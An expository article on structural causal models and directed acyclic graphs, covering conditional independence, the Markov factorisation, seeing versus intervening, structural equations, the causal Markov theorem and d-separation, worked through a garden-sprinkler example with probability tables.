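# Structural causal models: how independent noise and autonomous mechanisms give a directed acyclic graph a causal reading

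## Background: what a graph says about probabilities and what a causal claim adds

A structural causal model describes a system with one equation for each variable, which sets that variable's value from its direct causes and a random background term. A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, represents such a model by drawing the variables as points with arrows between some of them, so that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use the two together to predict the effects of acting on a system, often from non-experimental data. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so simply comparing participants with everyone else mixes the effect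 of the programme with the effect of who joined it.

Statisticians also use DAGs to record compactly which variables carry information about which others, without claiming anything about causes. These DAGs look the same as causal ones. The conditions a system must meet for the arrows to represent causes can be stated fairly exactly, starting with ordinary probability.

### Joint, conditional, independent

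The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to bring DAGs into the study of causes, has long used a garden path as an example. The version in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) has five variables: the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement gets wet, and wetness affects whether the pavement is slippery. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two seasons, dry and rainy. The following table gives illustrative probabilities for each combination of season and sprinkler on a randomly chosen day.

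| | Sprinkler on | Sprinkler off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry season | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Rainy season | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The four inner numbers are the joint distribution of the two variables. A conditional probability is one of these numbers divided by its row or column total. The probability that the sprinkler is on, given that it is the dry season, is P(on | dry) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7. In the rainy season it is 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2. Rearranging the definition gives the product rule, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), and nearly everything below depends on it.

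In the same example, it rains on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of rainy-season days, and within a season these probabilities are the same whether the sprinkler is on or off. Rain and sprinkler are then conditionally independent given the season. In general, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z) for all values. When the probabilities are positive, this is equivalent to P(x | y, z) = P(x | z), which means that once Z is known, learning Y does not change the probability of X. Philosophers say that Z "screens off" X from Y, a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces to Hans Reichenbach.

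Conditional independence does not imply plain independence. Over the year, it rains on 30% of days and the sprinkler runs on 50%. If they were independent, they would coincide on 15% of days, but they coincide on only 9% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 from the dry season plus 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 from the rainy one). Someone who does not know the season and sees the sprinkler running should lower the probability of rain from 30% to 18%.

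Learning a fact can also make independent variables dependent. Two fair coin flips are independent, but they become dependent for someone who learns that at least one came up tails, since a head on the first then guarantees a tail on the second. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, uses this example to explain why information about a common effect makes independent causes dependent.

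### Graphs and the Markov factorisation

The vocabulary of DAGs comes from family trees. If an arrow runs from season to sprinkler, season is a parent of sprinkler and sprinkler is a child of season. A variable's ancestors are the variables from which one can reach it by following arrows forwards, and its descendants are those one can reach from it. Many authors also count each variable among its own descendants, only to make theorems easier to state. In the garden, season is an ancestor of all the other variables, and slipperiness is a descendant of all the others. Wang and colleagues stress that at this stage the graph has neither a statistical nor a causal meaning.

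It gets a statistical meaning from the Markov factorisation. A joint distribution has this property relative to a given DAG when it equals a product with one factor per variable, each factor conditional on that variable's parents alone:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × P(v₂ | pa₂) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. For the garden it reads

P(season) P(rain | season) P(sprinkler | season) P(wet | rain, sprinkler) P(slippery | wet).

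If the variables are ordered so that parents come before children, the product rule gives a factorisation of any distribution in which each factor is conditional on all the earlier variables. The Markov factorisation conditions each variable only on its parents, and dropping the other earlier variables assumes a conditional independence. For instance, dropping season and rain from the last factor assumes that they have no further bearing on slipperiness once one knows whether the pavement is wet. The graph therefore constrains the distribution only through its missing arrows. If a DAG has an arrow between every pair of variables, no variables are dropped, and any distribution factorises along it.

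A distribution may factorise according to one graph but not another. If a graph contains only rain and sprinkler, with no arrow between them, the factorisation implies that the two coincide on 15% of days. They coincide on 9%, so the distribution does not factorise according to that graph. It does once season is added to the graph with an arrow to each.

A Bayesian network is a DAG together with a conditional distribution for each variable given its parents. The product of these distributions is the joint distribution. In practice, the network is useful because it can need far fewer numbers than a full joint table. Five two-valued variables have 32 possible combinations, so a full table needs 31 separate numbers, while the garden network needs 11. The conditional probabilities are also easier for people to judge than joint ones. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, observed that people judge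 quickly and reliably how likely a complication is in a patient with a given disease, but struggle with the probability of a long conjunction.

### The arrow has no causal direction yet

Take season and sprinkler alone. With the arrow from season to sprinkler, the network stores P(dry) = 0.6, P(on | dry) = 0.7 and P(on | rainy) = 0.2. Now reverse the arrow. The network must store P(on) = 0.5, P(dry | on) = 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84 and P(dry | off) = 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36. Multiply out and the table comes back exactly: 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42, 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18, and so on for the other two cells. Nothing here depends on the numbers. The product rule holds in both orders,

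P(x) P(y | x) = P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y),

so X → Y and Y → X both factorise any joint distribution of two variables. No quantity of data on season and sprinkler could favour one Bayesian network over the other on the strength of the factorisation. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, makes the point with fire and smoke, and notes that most people find the equivalence uncomfortable. They know which one causes the other, and they expect the arrow to show it.

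With three variables, conditional independences can sometimes reveal the direction of arrows. The chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply only that X and Z are independent given Y, and statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. The graph X → Y ← Z instead implies that X and Z are independent outright. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two DAGs fit exactly the same distributions if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same head-to-head meetings, where arrows from two unjoined variables point into a third. But such a meeting need not represent two causes with a common effect. Pearl grants that a DAG used as a record of independences need not imply causation and may follow any ordering of the variables, chronological or otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that the independence pattern of X → Y ← Z also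 fits a system in which hidden common causes connect X with Y and Y with Z, and neither X nor Z has any effect on Y.

### Seeing and setting

The two season–sprinkler networks agree about everything one could observe. They come apart when somebody walks into the garden and turns the tap.

If we *see* that the sprinkler is on, we learn something about why it is on. The probability that it is the dry season rises from 0.60 to 0.84, and so the probability of rain falls from 0.30 to 0.18. If we *set* the sprinkler on by hand, we override whatever normally determines its state. We then learn nothing about the season from its state, and the two probabilities stay at 0.60 and 0.30. Pearl's notation distinguishes the two cases: P(rain | on) = 0.18 is the probability of rain when we find the sprinkler running, and P(rain | do(on)) = 0.30 is the probability of rain when we make it run. A randomised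 drug trial works on the same principle. A coin toss determines who takes the drug, so education and health insurance, which normally affect who takes it, no longer do.

That calculation assumed that season drives sprinkler. The equivalent chain, sprinkler → season → rain, fits the observations equally well. But if its arrows are read as causes, turning the sprinkler on would bring about a dry season with probability 0.84 and cut the chance of rain to 0.84 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.18. This is obviously wrong only because we already know how seasons work; the joint distribution doesn't reveal the error. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that a Bayesian network encodes one joint distribution, whereas a causal model encodes a family of distributions, one for each possible intervention, including the undisturbed distribution.

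Pearl writes in the 2009 survey that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption", one that observational data cannot test. Such assumptions are needed because the laws of probability do not determine how one feature of a distribution changes when someone alters another. For example, association alone cannot identify a confounder (a variable that distorts the apparent effect of X on Y). An old textbook definition counts any variable associated with both X and Y, but that includes variables through which X acts on Y, which do not distort the effect. Telling the two apart requires knowing the direction of influence. More data does not reduce the need for causal assumptions. A statistician's starting guess about a parameter matters less as the sample grows, but the assumption that a treatment does not change a patient's sex matters just as much however large the sample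 is.

Some results look like exceptions. For example, if the equations are linear and the background terms are independent and not normally distributed, the joint distribution of two variables is enough to tell which one causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rightly calls such results remarkable, but they depend on assumptions about the form of the process that produced the data. They still need a causal premise, though a quite general one can be enough to establish the direction of causation.

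Pearl's companion claim, that causal analysis needs notation beyond the probability calculus, is easier to dispute. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues against it and gives the variables under intervention their own starred symbols. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, had already described an equivalent treatment in which interventions are extra variables and ordinary conditioning gives their effects. Either notation therefore seems acceptable. Causal assumptions are still needed, though, because somebody has to state how the variables under intervention relate to the undisturbed ones, and the 2025 paper shows that Markov-equivalent graphs give different answers to that question.

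### Where the pieces came from

The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the forerunners of these graphs. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) recounts that he invented the method in 1918 and in 1920 used a diagram to attribute 42.2% of the variation in guinea pigs' coat patterns to heredity, 57.5% to irregularities of development and very little to the environment. He published a general account in 1921. Its opening, which *Sewall Wright, path analysis and d-separation* (2016) reprints, describes combining measured correlations with whatever causal knowledge the investigator has, so the method relied on causal assumptions from the start. Statisticians mostly ignored path analysis for decades. Bayesian networks were developed in the 1980s for a different purpose, to model how people and machines might update beliefs by passing messages along the links. Pearl already described the arrows as direct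 causal influences in 1985, although the product formula doesn't require that interpretation. The two lines of work met in the 1990s. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines used DAGs to predict interventions in a 1993 book, and two years later Pearl treated each variable and its parents as an autonomous physical mechanism with a random disturbance, an idea he credited to econometricians of the 1930s and 1940s.

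### Two assumptions to add

That last step replaces each conditional probability with an equation that determines the variable from its parents and a background term called noise. The sprinkler's noise might include a sticky valve or a forgetful gardener. Two assumptions about these equations give the graph its causal reading.

The first is that the noise terms are independent of one another, which guarantees the Markov factorisation. If the gardener checks the forecast before switching the sprinkler on, whatever brings the rain also affects the sprinkler. Rain and sprinkler then remain associated within each season, so the joint distribution no longer factorises along the graph.

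Independent noise alone does not determine the direction of an arrow. One can write an equation for the season in terms of the sprinkler that reproduces the table exactly. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, independently of the sprinkler, and sets the season to dry if the number is below 0.84 when the sprinkler is on, or below 0.36 when it is off. But this equation would fail if someone turned the sprinkler on or off by hand, because that would not change the season. The second assumption, autonomy, excludes such equations by requiring each one to describe a mechanism that stays the same when someone changes the others. A factor estimated from undisturbed days therefore still holds after an intervention on another variable.

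## Writing the equations and drawing the graph

Formally, a structural causal model, or SCM, has four parts:

- endogenous variables V₁, …, Vₙ, whose values the model's own equations determine;
- noise terms U₁, …, Uₙ, also called exogenous variables, whose values the model leaves unexplained;
- a function fᵢ for each endogenous variable, which sets its value from its parents and its noise: Vᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ);
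- a probability distribution over the noise terms.

Each function describes a mechanism, the process that sets that one variable.

Authors differ on how much the definition should require. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, require the noise terms to be independent, and so does *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025). Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, use no probabilities in their basic definition and let one background variable appear in several equations. In their model of a forest fire, a single variable with four possible values determines both whether lightning strikes and whether an arsonist drops a match. Allowing dependent noise in the definition is useful because independence then becomes a separate assumption that one can examine. An SCM is Markovian if its graph has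 no cycles and its noise terms are jointly independent.

The four parts have causal content only if we claim that the functions describe how a real system works. Peters and colleagues note that their definition is purely mathematical, even though it uses causal terms like "direct cause".

### Why the equations run one way

Pearl introduces structural equations with a disease and one of its symptoms, in the style of Sewall Wright. If x is the severity of the disease and y the severity of the symptom, then

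y = bx + u,

where u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. Say b = 2. A patient with x = 3 and u = 1 has a symptom of severity 7. Algebra allows us to solve for x, which gives x = (y − u)/b, and for this patient the result is correct: (7 − 1)/2 = 3.

If a drug forces the patient's symptom down to 1 without affecting the disease, the rearranged equation gives x = (1 − 1)/2 = 0, as if the drug had cured the disease. But x is still 3, because the drug has overridden only the process that normally sets y and left the process that sets x unchanged. Both forms of the equation hold for every untreated patient, but only the first describes a process that exists.

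Many authors therefore write y := bx + u, with the symbol that some programming languages use to store a value in a variable. Peters and colleagues avoid the phrase "structural equations" and call them assignments. In Halpern and Hitchcock's forest fire example, if either lightning (L) or a dropped match (M) is enough to start a fire (F), the assignment is F := max(L, M), with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the fire starts in some third way, F is 1, but it doesn't follow that lightning struck or that anyone dropped a match.

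*The Reticular Action Model*, a text on structural equation modelling, denies that the equals sign is a "stores into" operator. It holds that the equations only balance their two sides, and it credits Wright with the warning that they are not causal statements. That reading is good enough for fitting correlations, but it can't determine what the drug does, because y = bx + u and x = (y − u)/b both balance. Wright supplied the direction by drawing a diagram next to the equations. When Henry Niles accused him in 1922 of confusing association with causation, he replied that he had "never made the preposterous claim" that his coefficients were a general formula for deducing causes. Bollen and Pearl (2012), in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, retell the exchange and complain that the same misunderstanding was still common ninety years later.

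### Noise and residuals

A regression equation can look exactly like a structural one, which causes part of the confusion. In a regression, the analyst picks the line that best predicts y from x. The residual is the prediction error, and it is uncorrelated with x by construction, whatever actually causes y. Bollen and Pearl point out that if prediction is the only aim, the analyst can also reverse the equation and predict x from y.

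The noise in a structural equation stands for real causes that the model omits. David Kenny explained this in a letter on Pearl's blog, *Causality and the mystical error terms* (2000). If the true equation is y = Bx + Cz + Dq + … + r, where r is truly random, and the model includes only x, then the noise is Cz + Dq + … + r. This sum may be correlated with x.

Suppose that a weak immune system makes the disease worse and also adds to the symptom directly. With b still equal to 2, let x have variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with u. The regression slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, which is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The residual is y − 2.5x = u − 0.5x, and its covariance with x is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so checking whether the residual is correlated with x would not detect the problem. But if a doctor reduces the disease by one unit, the symptom will fall by 2, because the extra 0.5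 in the slope comes from the immune system.

Pearl stresses that b means the same thing whether or not the noise is correlated with x. Correlation only makes b harder to estimate from observational data. In a structural model, zero correlation between x and the noise is a claim about the world that must be justified, whereas in a regression it follows from how the error is calculated.

### A garden in four equations

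For a complete example, take a simpler version of the garden with new probabilities and no separate variable for rain. Z is 1 in the dry season and 0 in the rainy season. X is 1 if the sprinkler is on, Y is 1 if the pavement is wet, and S is 1 if it is slippery. The assignments are:

Z := U_Z

X := 1 if U_X < 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0

Y := 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.5X + 0.3(1 − Z), otherwise 0

S := 1 if U_S < 0.1 + 0.8Y, otherwise 0

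U_Z is a fair coin flip with value 1 or 0. U_X, U_Y and U_S are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. All four noise terms are independent.

A uniform number falls below 0.8 with probability 0.8, so each threshold is also a probability. The sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 20% of rainy-season days. For the pavement, the third assignment gives these probabilities of being wet:

| | Sprinkler off | Sprinkler on |
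|---|---|---|
| Dry season | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Rainy season | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The term 0.3(1 − Z) represents the extra rain in the rainy season. U_Y represents chance variation from day to day, including other sources of water. For the corresponding noise term in the larger garden model, Pearl suggests morning dew or a firefighting helicopter.

We simulate one day by drawing the noise values and then evaluating the equations in the order listed. For example, the draw might be U_Z = 0, U_X = 0.55, U_Y = 0.35 and U_S = 0.72.

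1. Z = 0, so it is the rainy season.
2. The threshold for the sprinkler is 0.2. Since 0.55 is not below it, X = 0 and the sprinkler is off.
3. The threshold for wetness is 0.1 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.4. Since 0.35 is below it, Y = 1 and the pavement is wet.
4. The threshold for slipperiness is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. Since 0.72 is below it, S = 1 and the pavement is slippery.

All the chance is in the noise. Once we know the four noise values, nothing else about the day is random.

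### Reading the arrows off the functions

The functions determine the graph, so we can now draw it without further judgement. Under the rule in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (Makhija, 2026), there is an arrow from W to V when changing W, with the noise and all other variables held fixed, can change the value that V's function returns.

On the simulated day, Z = 0, X = 0 and U_Y = 0.35, so the pavement is wet (Y = 1). If we change only Z to 1, the threshold for wetness drops from 0.4 to 0.1 and Y becomes 0, so there is an arrow from Z to Y. If we instead change only X to 1, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and Y stays at 1. There is still an arrow from X to Y, because an arrow requires only that changing X can change Y in some case. With U_Y = 0.6 and Z still 0, changing X from 0 to 1 changes Y from 0 to 1.

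Slipperiness doesn't respond to Z in this sense, because changing the season while Y stays fixed has no effect on S, whatever U_S is. The season can still affect slipperiness through the wetness of the pavement, but this indirect effect gets no arrow of its own. The full graph has four arrows: Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y and Y → S.

An arrow doesn't guarantee an overall effect either. If we rerun the simulated day with Z = 1 and the other noise values unchanged, the sprinkler now comes on, because 0.55 is below 0.8. The threshold for wetness is 0.6, and the pavement is wet again. The dry season removed the rain but turned on the sprinkler, and on this day the two changes cancelled out. Makhija constructs a model in which the effects cancel for every noise value. B copies A, and Y is 1 exactly when A and B differ. Both A and B have arrows into Y, but Y is always 0 whichever value we set A to.

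People often draw the graph first and write the functions later, or never write them at all. The arrows then show which dependencies the modeller permits, and the functions may not use all of them. Makhija calls a model compatible when every actual dependency has an arrow, and exact when there are no other arrows. For example, a cautious modeller might draw Z → S in case the season affects slipperiness directly, and then find that the function for S ignores Z. Peters and colleagues avoid unused arrows by convention, treating Y := 0·X + N and Y := N as the same model and drawing the graph for the second.

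Pearl says that a path diagram's causal assumptions are in its missing arrows, because wrongly omitting an arrow makes the model false, while including an unneeded one does little harm. An arrow allows for a direct effect of some size, to be estimated from data, so leaving an arrow out means assuming that the effect is exactly zero. Pearl marks dependence between noise terms with a dashed double-headed arrow, and leaving one out likewise means assuming that the two terms are unrelated. Four variables allow twelve possible arrows, and the garden graph has four of them. The eight missing arrows and the six pairs of noise terms with no dashed arrow between them make fourteen assumptions.

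Some of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as the claim that a slippery pavement doesn't affect the season. Others are risky. For example, leaving out Z → S assumes that the rainy season makes the pavement slippery only by making it wet, which is false if the season also covers the pavement with fallen leaves.

Bollen and Pearl use linear models with four variables to show what such assumptions make possible. If a model has all twelve possible arrows and lets all the noise terms be correlated, it assumes almost nothing, and no amount of data can determine any of its coefficients. If the variables form a chain, with nine coefficients and all six noise covariances set to zero, the data determine the three remaining coefficients and can also contradict the model. Bollen and Pearl think defenders of these models invited criticism by arguing for the arrows they had drawn and paying less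 attention to the ones they had left out.

### One solution for each noise value

The hand simulation worked because each function needed only values we had already computed. Makhija proves that this is always possible in an acyclic model, and that for every setting of the noise, exactly one set of values satisfies all the assignments. Because there are no cycles, we can list the variables so that parents come before children. The first variable has no parents, so the noise alone fixes its value. The second can depend only on the first and the noise, so its value is fixed too, and so on down the list. Any solution must have these same values, so there is only one. Makhija also checked the result by computer in the proof language Lean.

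A distribution over the noise therefore determines a distribution over all the other variables. The probability of any combination of season, sprinkler, wetness and slipperiness is the total probability of the noise values that lead to it.

Cyclic models have no such guarantee. Suppose a sensor turns the sprinkler off whenever the pavement is wet and on whenever it is dry, and the sprinkler is the only source of water. The assignments X := 1 − Y and Y := X then have no solution, whereas X := Y and Y := X would have two. Some cyclic models do have a unique solution, but it can be hard to interpret. The assignments x := 2y + 1 and y := 2x + 1 hold together only when both variables are −1, but if we start both at 0 and apply the assignments repeatedly, they go to 1, 3, 7 and so on, moving away from −1. Peters and colleagues give the general condition under which a linear cyclic system converges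 to its solution, and it is stricter than the condition for having a unique solution. Often the simplest remedy is to split the variables by time, so that wetness at nine o'clock sets the sprinkler at five past nine and the cycle disappears.

### What the modeller has to choose

The rule for drawing arrows applies only after someone has chosen the variables. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that this choice is partly subjective, but that the world determines which equations are correct once it is made. They give reasons for and against particular choices, but don't think these will usually single out one best set of variables.

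The choice of variables limits which questions we can answer with the model. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) also uses the example of a forest fire. If no variable represents unattended campfires, the model can't include a campfire as a cause. Similarly, we can't use the four-variable garden model to work out what would happen if it rained on a dry-season day, because it has no variable for rain.

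Leaving rain out is otherwise harmless as long as it affects only the pavement, because the modeller can leave a cause of one variable to the noise. Leaving out a cause of two variables makes their noise terms dependent. If we dropped the season from the garden model, for example, it would become part of the noise of both the sprinkler and the pavement.

A variable also needs the right set of values, which can depend on what else is in the model. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose front door sticks and opens only with a solid push. To model the door alone, two values for the push are enough, one for a solid push and one for anything less. If the model also includes a burglar alarm that any push sets off, the variable needs a third value to distinguish a normal push from no push.

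Variables that are too coarse can make the effect of an intervention ambiguous. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, uses the example of total cholesterol and heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, with HDL, which protects against it. The same total can come from low HDL and high LDL or from medium levels of both, so "set total cholesterol to medium" describes several interventions with different effects. The variable "wet" in the garden example could have the same problem. If rain floods the pavement, the sprinkler only dampens it, and flooded pavement is more slippery, then S would depend on where the water came from even among wet pavements, and the graph would be missing arrows into S.

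Averaging can even make the direction of causation ambiguous until we specify which actions are available. In an example from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), X₁ affects Y₁ and Y₂ affects X₂, but the modeller looks only at the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. Someone who can act only on X₁ and Y₁ will find that the X average affects the Y average and not the reverse, while someone who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ will find the opposite.

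Very fine-grained variables avoid this ambiguity but may be useless. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) remarks that it is hard to imagine making sense of a causal model of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

Some bad choices of variables lead to combinations of values that make no sense. *Discovering Agents* (2022) recommends that a variable's values cover every possibility without overlapping, and that no value of one variable logically exclude a value of another. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock that breaks the first rule, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and a variable is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. The variable has no value for the case where both rocks hit or neither does. Breaking the second rule, by including variables that are linked by definition, also causes problems for modularity.

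*Discovering Agents* adds that it should be clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. Nobody can change the season, but Dong argues that an ideal intervention needs only to be conceivable. For example, no one can double the distance to the moon, but we can use Newtonian mechanics to work out what that would do to the tides. Similarly, someone who knows how rain and gardeners respond to the season can reason about intervening on it.

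Dong also says that the choice of variables depends on the purpose of the study. Total cholesterol is a poor variable for studying heart disease, but it might be a good one for an outcome on which LDL and HDL have the same effect.

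## Deriving the factorisation from independent noise

The causal Markov theorem states that every Markovian model, meaning one with an acyclic graph and jointly independent noise, generates a distribution that factorises along its graph. It holds for any functions, linear or not, and for any distribution of the individual noise terms. Pearl and Verma first presented the theorem in *A Theory of Inferred Causation* (1991), although Pearl notes that it was implicit in 1984 work by Kiiveri, Speed and Carlin.

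### The proof

Take a Markovian model with variables V₁, …, Vₙ.

1. List the variables so that parents come before children. An acyclic graph always allows this.
2. Trace each variable back to the noise. As in the hand simulation, each one is fixed by its own noise and the noise of variables earlier in the list, so V₁, …, Vᵢ₋₁ are all functions of U₁, …, Uᵢ₋₁.
3. Since the noise terms are jointly independent, Uᵢ is independent of U₁, …, Uᵢ₋₁ taken together, and so of anything computed from them. In particular, it is independent of V₁, …, Vᵢ₋₁ taken together.
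4. Now condition Vᵢ on all the earlier variables. Their values include the values of the parents, so Vᵢ equals fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ) with paᵢ fixed. By step 3, knowing the earlier variables doesn't change the distribution of Uᵢ. Therefore P(vᵢ | v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁) = P(fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ) = vᵢ). The right-hand side depends on the earlier variables only through the parents, so it equals P(vᵢ | paᵢ).
5. By the product rule, the joint distribution is the product of the terms P(vᵢ | v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁). Replace each with P(vᵢ | paᵢ), and the result is the Markov factorisation.

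For continuous variables, the same argument works with "Vᵢ is at most vᵢ" in place of "Vᵢ equals vᵢ".

In the four-variable garden, the order Z, X, Y, S puts parents first. Suppose we learn that it is the dry season and the sprinkler is on. Then U_Z = 1 and U_X is below 0.8, but U_Y is still uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold for wetness is 0.6, so the pavement is wet with probability 0.6. If we also learn that the pavement is wet, we know that U_Y is below 0.6, but we still know nothing about U_S. The pavement is then slippery with probability 0.9, whatever the season and whether the sprinkler is on or off.

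### What each assumption contributes

Steps 1 and 2 require an acyclic graph. In a loop, a variable's parents can depend on that variable's own noise. For example, the equations x := 0.5y + u_x and y := 0.5x + u_y give x = (u_x + 0.5u_y)/0.75. Here x is a parent of y but depends on u_y, so step 3 fails.

Step 3 requires the noise terms to be jointly independent, and pairwise independence isn't enough. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and U₃ is 1 exactly when the two flips differ. Any two of these are independent, but any two also determine the third. If three variables each copy their own noise term, the graph has no arrows, so the factorisation would give each of the eight combinations of values probability 1/8, even though four of them never occur.

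The proof does not use autonomy, because every step concerns the undisturbed system. The theorem therefore also applies to equations that would fail under intervention, such as the one that sets the season from the sprinkler.

### The garden's joint distribution

Multiplying the factors gives the joint distribution of season, sprinkler and wetness. For example, the probability of a dry-season day with the sprinkler on and the pavement wet is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24.

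| | Pavement not wet (Y = 0) | Pavement wet (Y = 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry season, sprinkler on (Z = 1, X = 1) | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Dry season, sprinkler off (Z = 1, X = 0) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Rainy season, sprinkler on (Z = 0, X = 1) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Rainy season, sprinkler off (Z = 0, X = 0) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The graph puts no restriction on these eight numbers, since it has an arrow between every pair of the three variables. It does restrict how slipperiness, S, depends on those variables. To include S in the table, we multiply each entry in the wet column by 0.9, and each entry in the other column by 0.1, to get the probability that the pavement is also slippery. The multiplier depends only on Y, so S is independent of X and Z given Y.

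When we don't know Y, knowing whether the sprinkler is on helps us predict whether the pavement is slippery. The pavement is wet on 66% of days when the sprinkler is on (0.33 out of 0.50) and 34% of days when it is off. The pavement is therefore slippery on 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 62.8% of days with the sprinkler on and 37.2% of days with it off. This difference disappears once we know whether the pavement is wet.

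A full probability table for four two-valued variables has 15 free numbers, but the garden's factorisation needs only 9. The other six would let P(S = 1) vary with season and sprinkler, three when the pavement is wet and three when it is dry. The garden's fourteen causal assumptions rule out this variation and imply nothing else about undisturbed days. Pearl makes a similar count for a chain of three variables. Its seven assumptions together imply one conditional independence, though none of them can be tested alone.

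### Reading independences off the graph

The local Markov property is that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. It gives some of the independences directly, without arithmetic on the product, which would be tedious in a larger graph. It follows from the proof above because, for any variable, we can choose an order that puts all its non-descendants before it. Step 4 then shows that the variable's distribution given those non-descendants depends only on its parents. Conversely, if every variable has the local Markov property, the product rule gives back the factorisation.

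The local property doesn't directly answer a question like "are rain and slipperiness independent given the sprinkler?", because the sprinkler is not the full set of parents of either. For such questions there is a graphical test called d-separation, where the "d" stands for "directional". It looks at paths, which are routes between two variables along the arrows in either direction. A set C of variables blocks a path in either of these cases:

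- the path contains a chain A → M → B or a fork A ← M → B, and M is in C;
- the path contains a collider A → M ← B, and neither M nor any descendant of M is in C.

If C blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given C in every distribution that factorises along the graph.

The garden's sprinkler (X), wetness (Y) and slipperiness (S) form a chain, X → Y → S. A second path from the sprinkler to slipperiness, X ← Z → Y → S, also passes through Y in the direction of the arrows, so knowing Y blocks both paths.

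In the larger garden, which has a separate variable for rain, season affects both rain and sprinkler, forming a fork. Knowing the season blocks the path through this fork. The other path between rain and sprinkler runs through wet pavement, a collider, and is blocked as long as we don't know whether the pavement is wet or slippery. So rain and sprinkler are independent given the season. But blocking a fork doesn't always make the two variables it connects independent. In the four-variable garden, knowing the season blocks X ← Z → Y, but the arrow X → Y remains, so sprinkler and wetness are still dependent.

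Suppose a timer runs the sprinkler on half of all days, whatever the season. This removes the arrow from Z to X and makes season and sprinkler independent. But they become dependent when we look only at days with wet pavement, which is a collider. On those days, the sprinkler is on 86% of the time in the dry season and 69% in the rainy season, because the water more often has another explanation in the rainy season. Slipperiness, a descendant of the collider, has a weaker effect of the same kind, with figures of 76% and 66% on slippery days. This effect is known as Berkson's paradox, after a 1946 paper.

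Wang and colleagues describe an equivalent test, which they credit to Lauritzen and others (1990). To find out whether C separates A from B:

1. Keep only A, B, C and their ancestors.
2. Draw a line between any two unjoined variables that have a common child.
3. Replace all arrows with plain lines, and check whether every route from A to B passes through C.

The result is called the moral graph because step 2 "marries" the parents. In the garden with the timer, if we ask about season and sprinkler without conditioning on anything, wetness drops out in step 1 and no line connects the two. If we condition on wetness, it stays in the graph, and step 2 joins its two parents.

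The moral graph also shows why the test works. If we sum the factorisation over the variables removed in step 1, their factors add up to 1 and drop out. Each remaining factor involves one variable and its parents, which are all joined to one another in the moral graph. If C separates A from B, no factor contains variables from both sides. The product then splits into one part for A's side and one for B's side, which is what conditional independence given C requires. Lauritzen's 1996 textbook proves that the factorisation, the local Markov property and d-separation are equivalent whenever the distribution has a density, which covers ordinary discrete and continuous cases.

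*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) uses these ideas for a very short proof of the causal Markov theorem. The proof adds each noise term to the graph as a variable with an arrow into the variable it feeds. Each original variable is then determined by its parents, so it trivially satisfies the local Markov property. Each noise term has no parents and, by joint independence, is independent of its non-descendants, which are functions of the other noise terms, so it satisfies the property too. D-separation therefore implies conditional independence in the enlarged graph, and also in the original graph inside it.

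### Independences that the graph does not imply

In the garden's table, the season and whether the pavement is wet are independent, though d-separation doesn't imply this. The pavement is wet on exactly half of the days in each season: (0.24 + 0.01)/0.5 = 0.5 in the dry season and (0.09 + 0.16)/0.5 = 0.5 in the rainy one. The dry season has less rain but more sprinkling, and with these numbers the two effects cancel. If the term for extra rain were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the pavement would be wet on 50% of dry-season days and 40% of rainy-season days.

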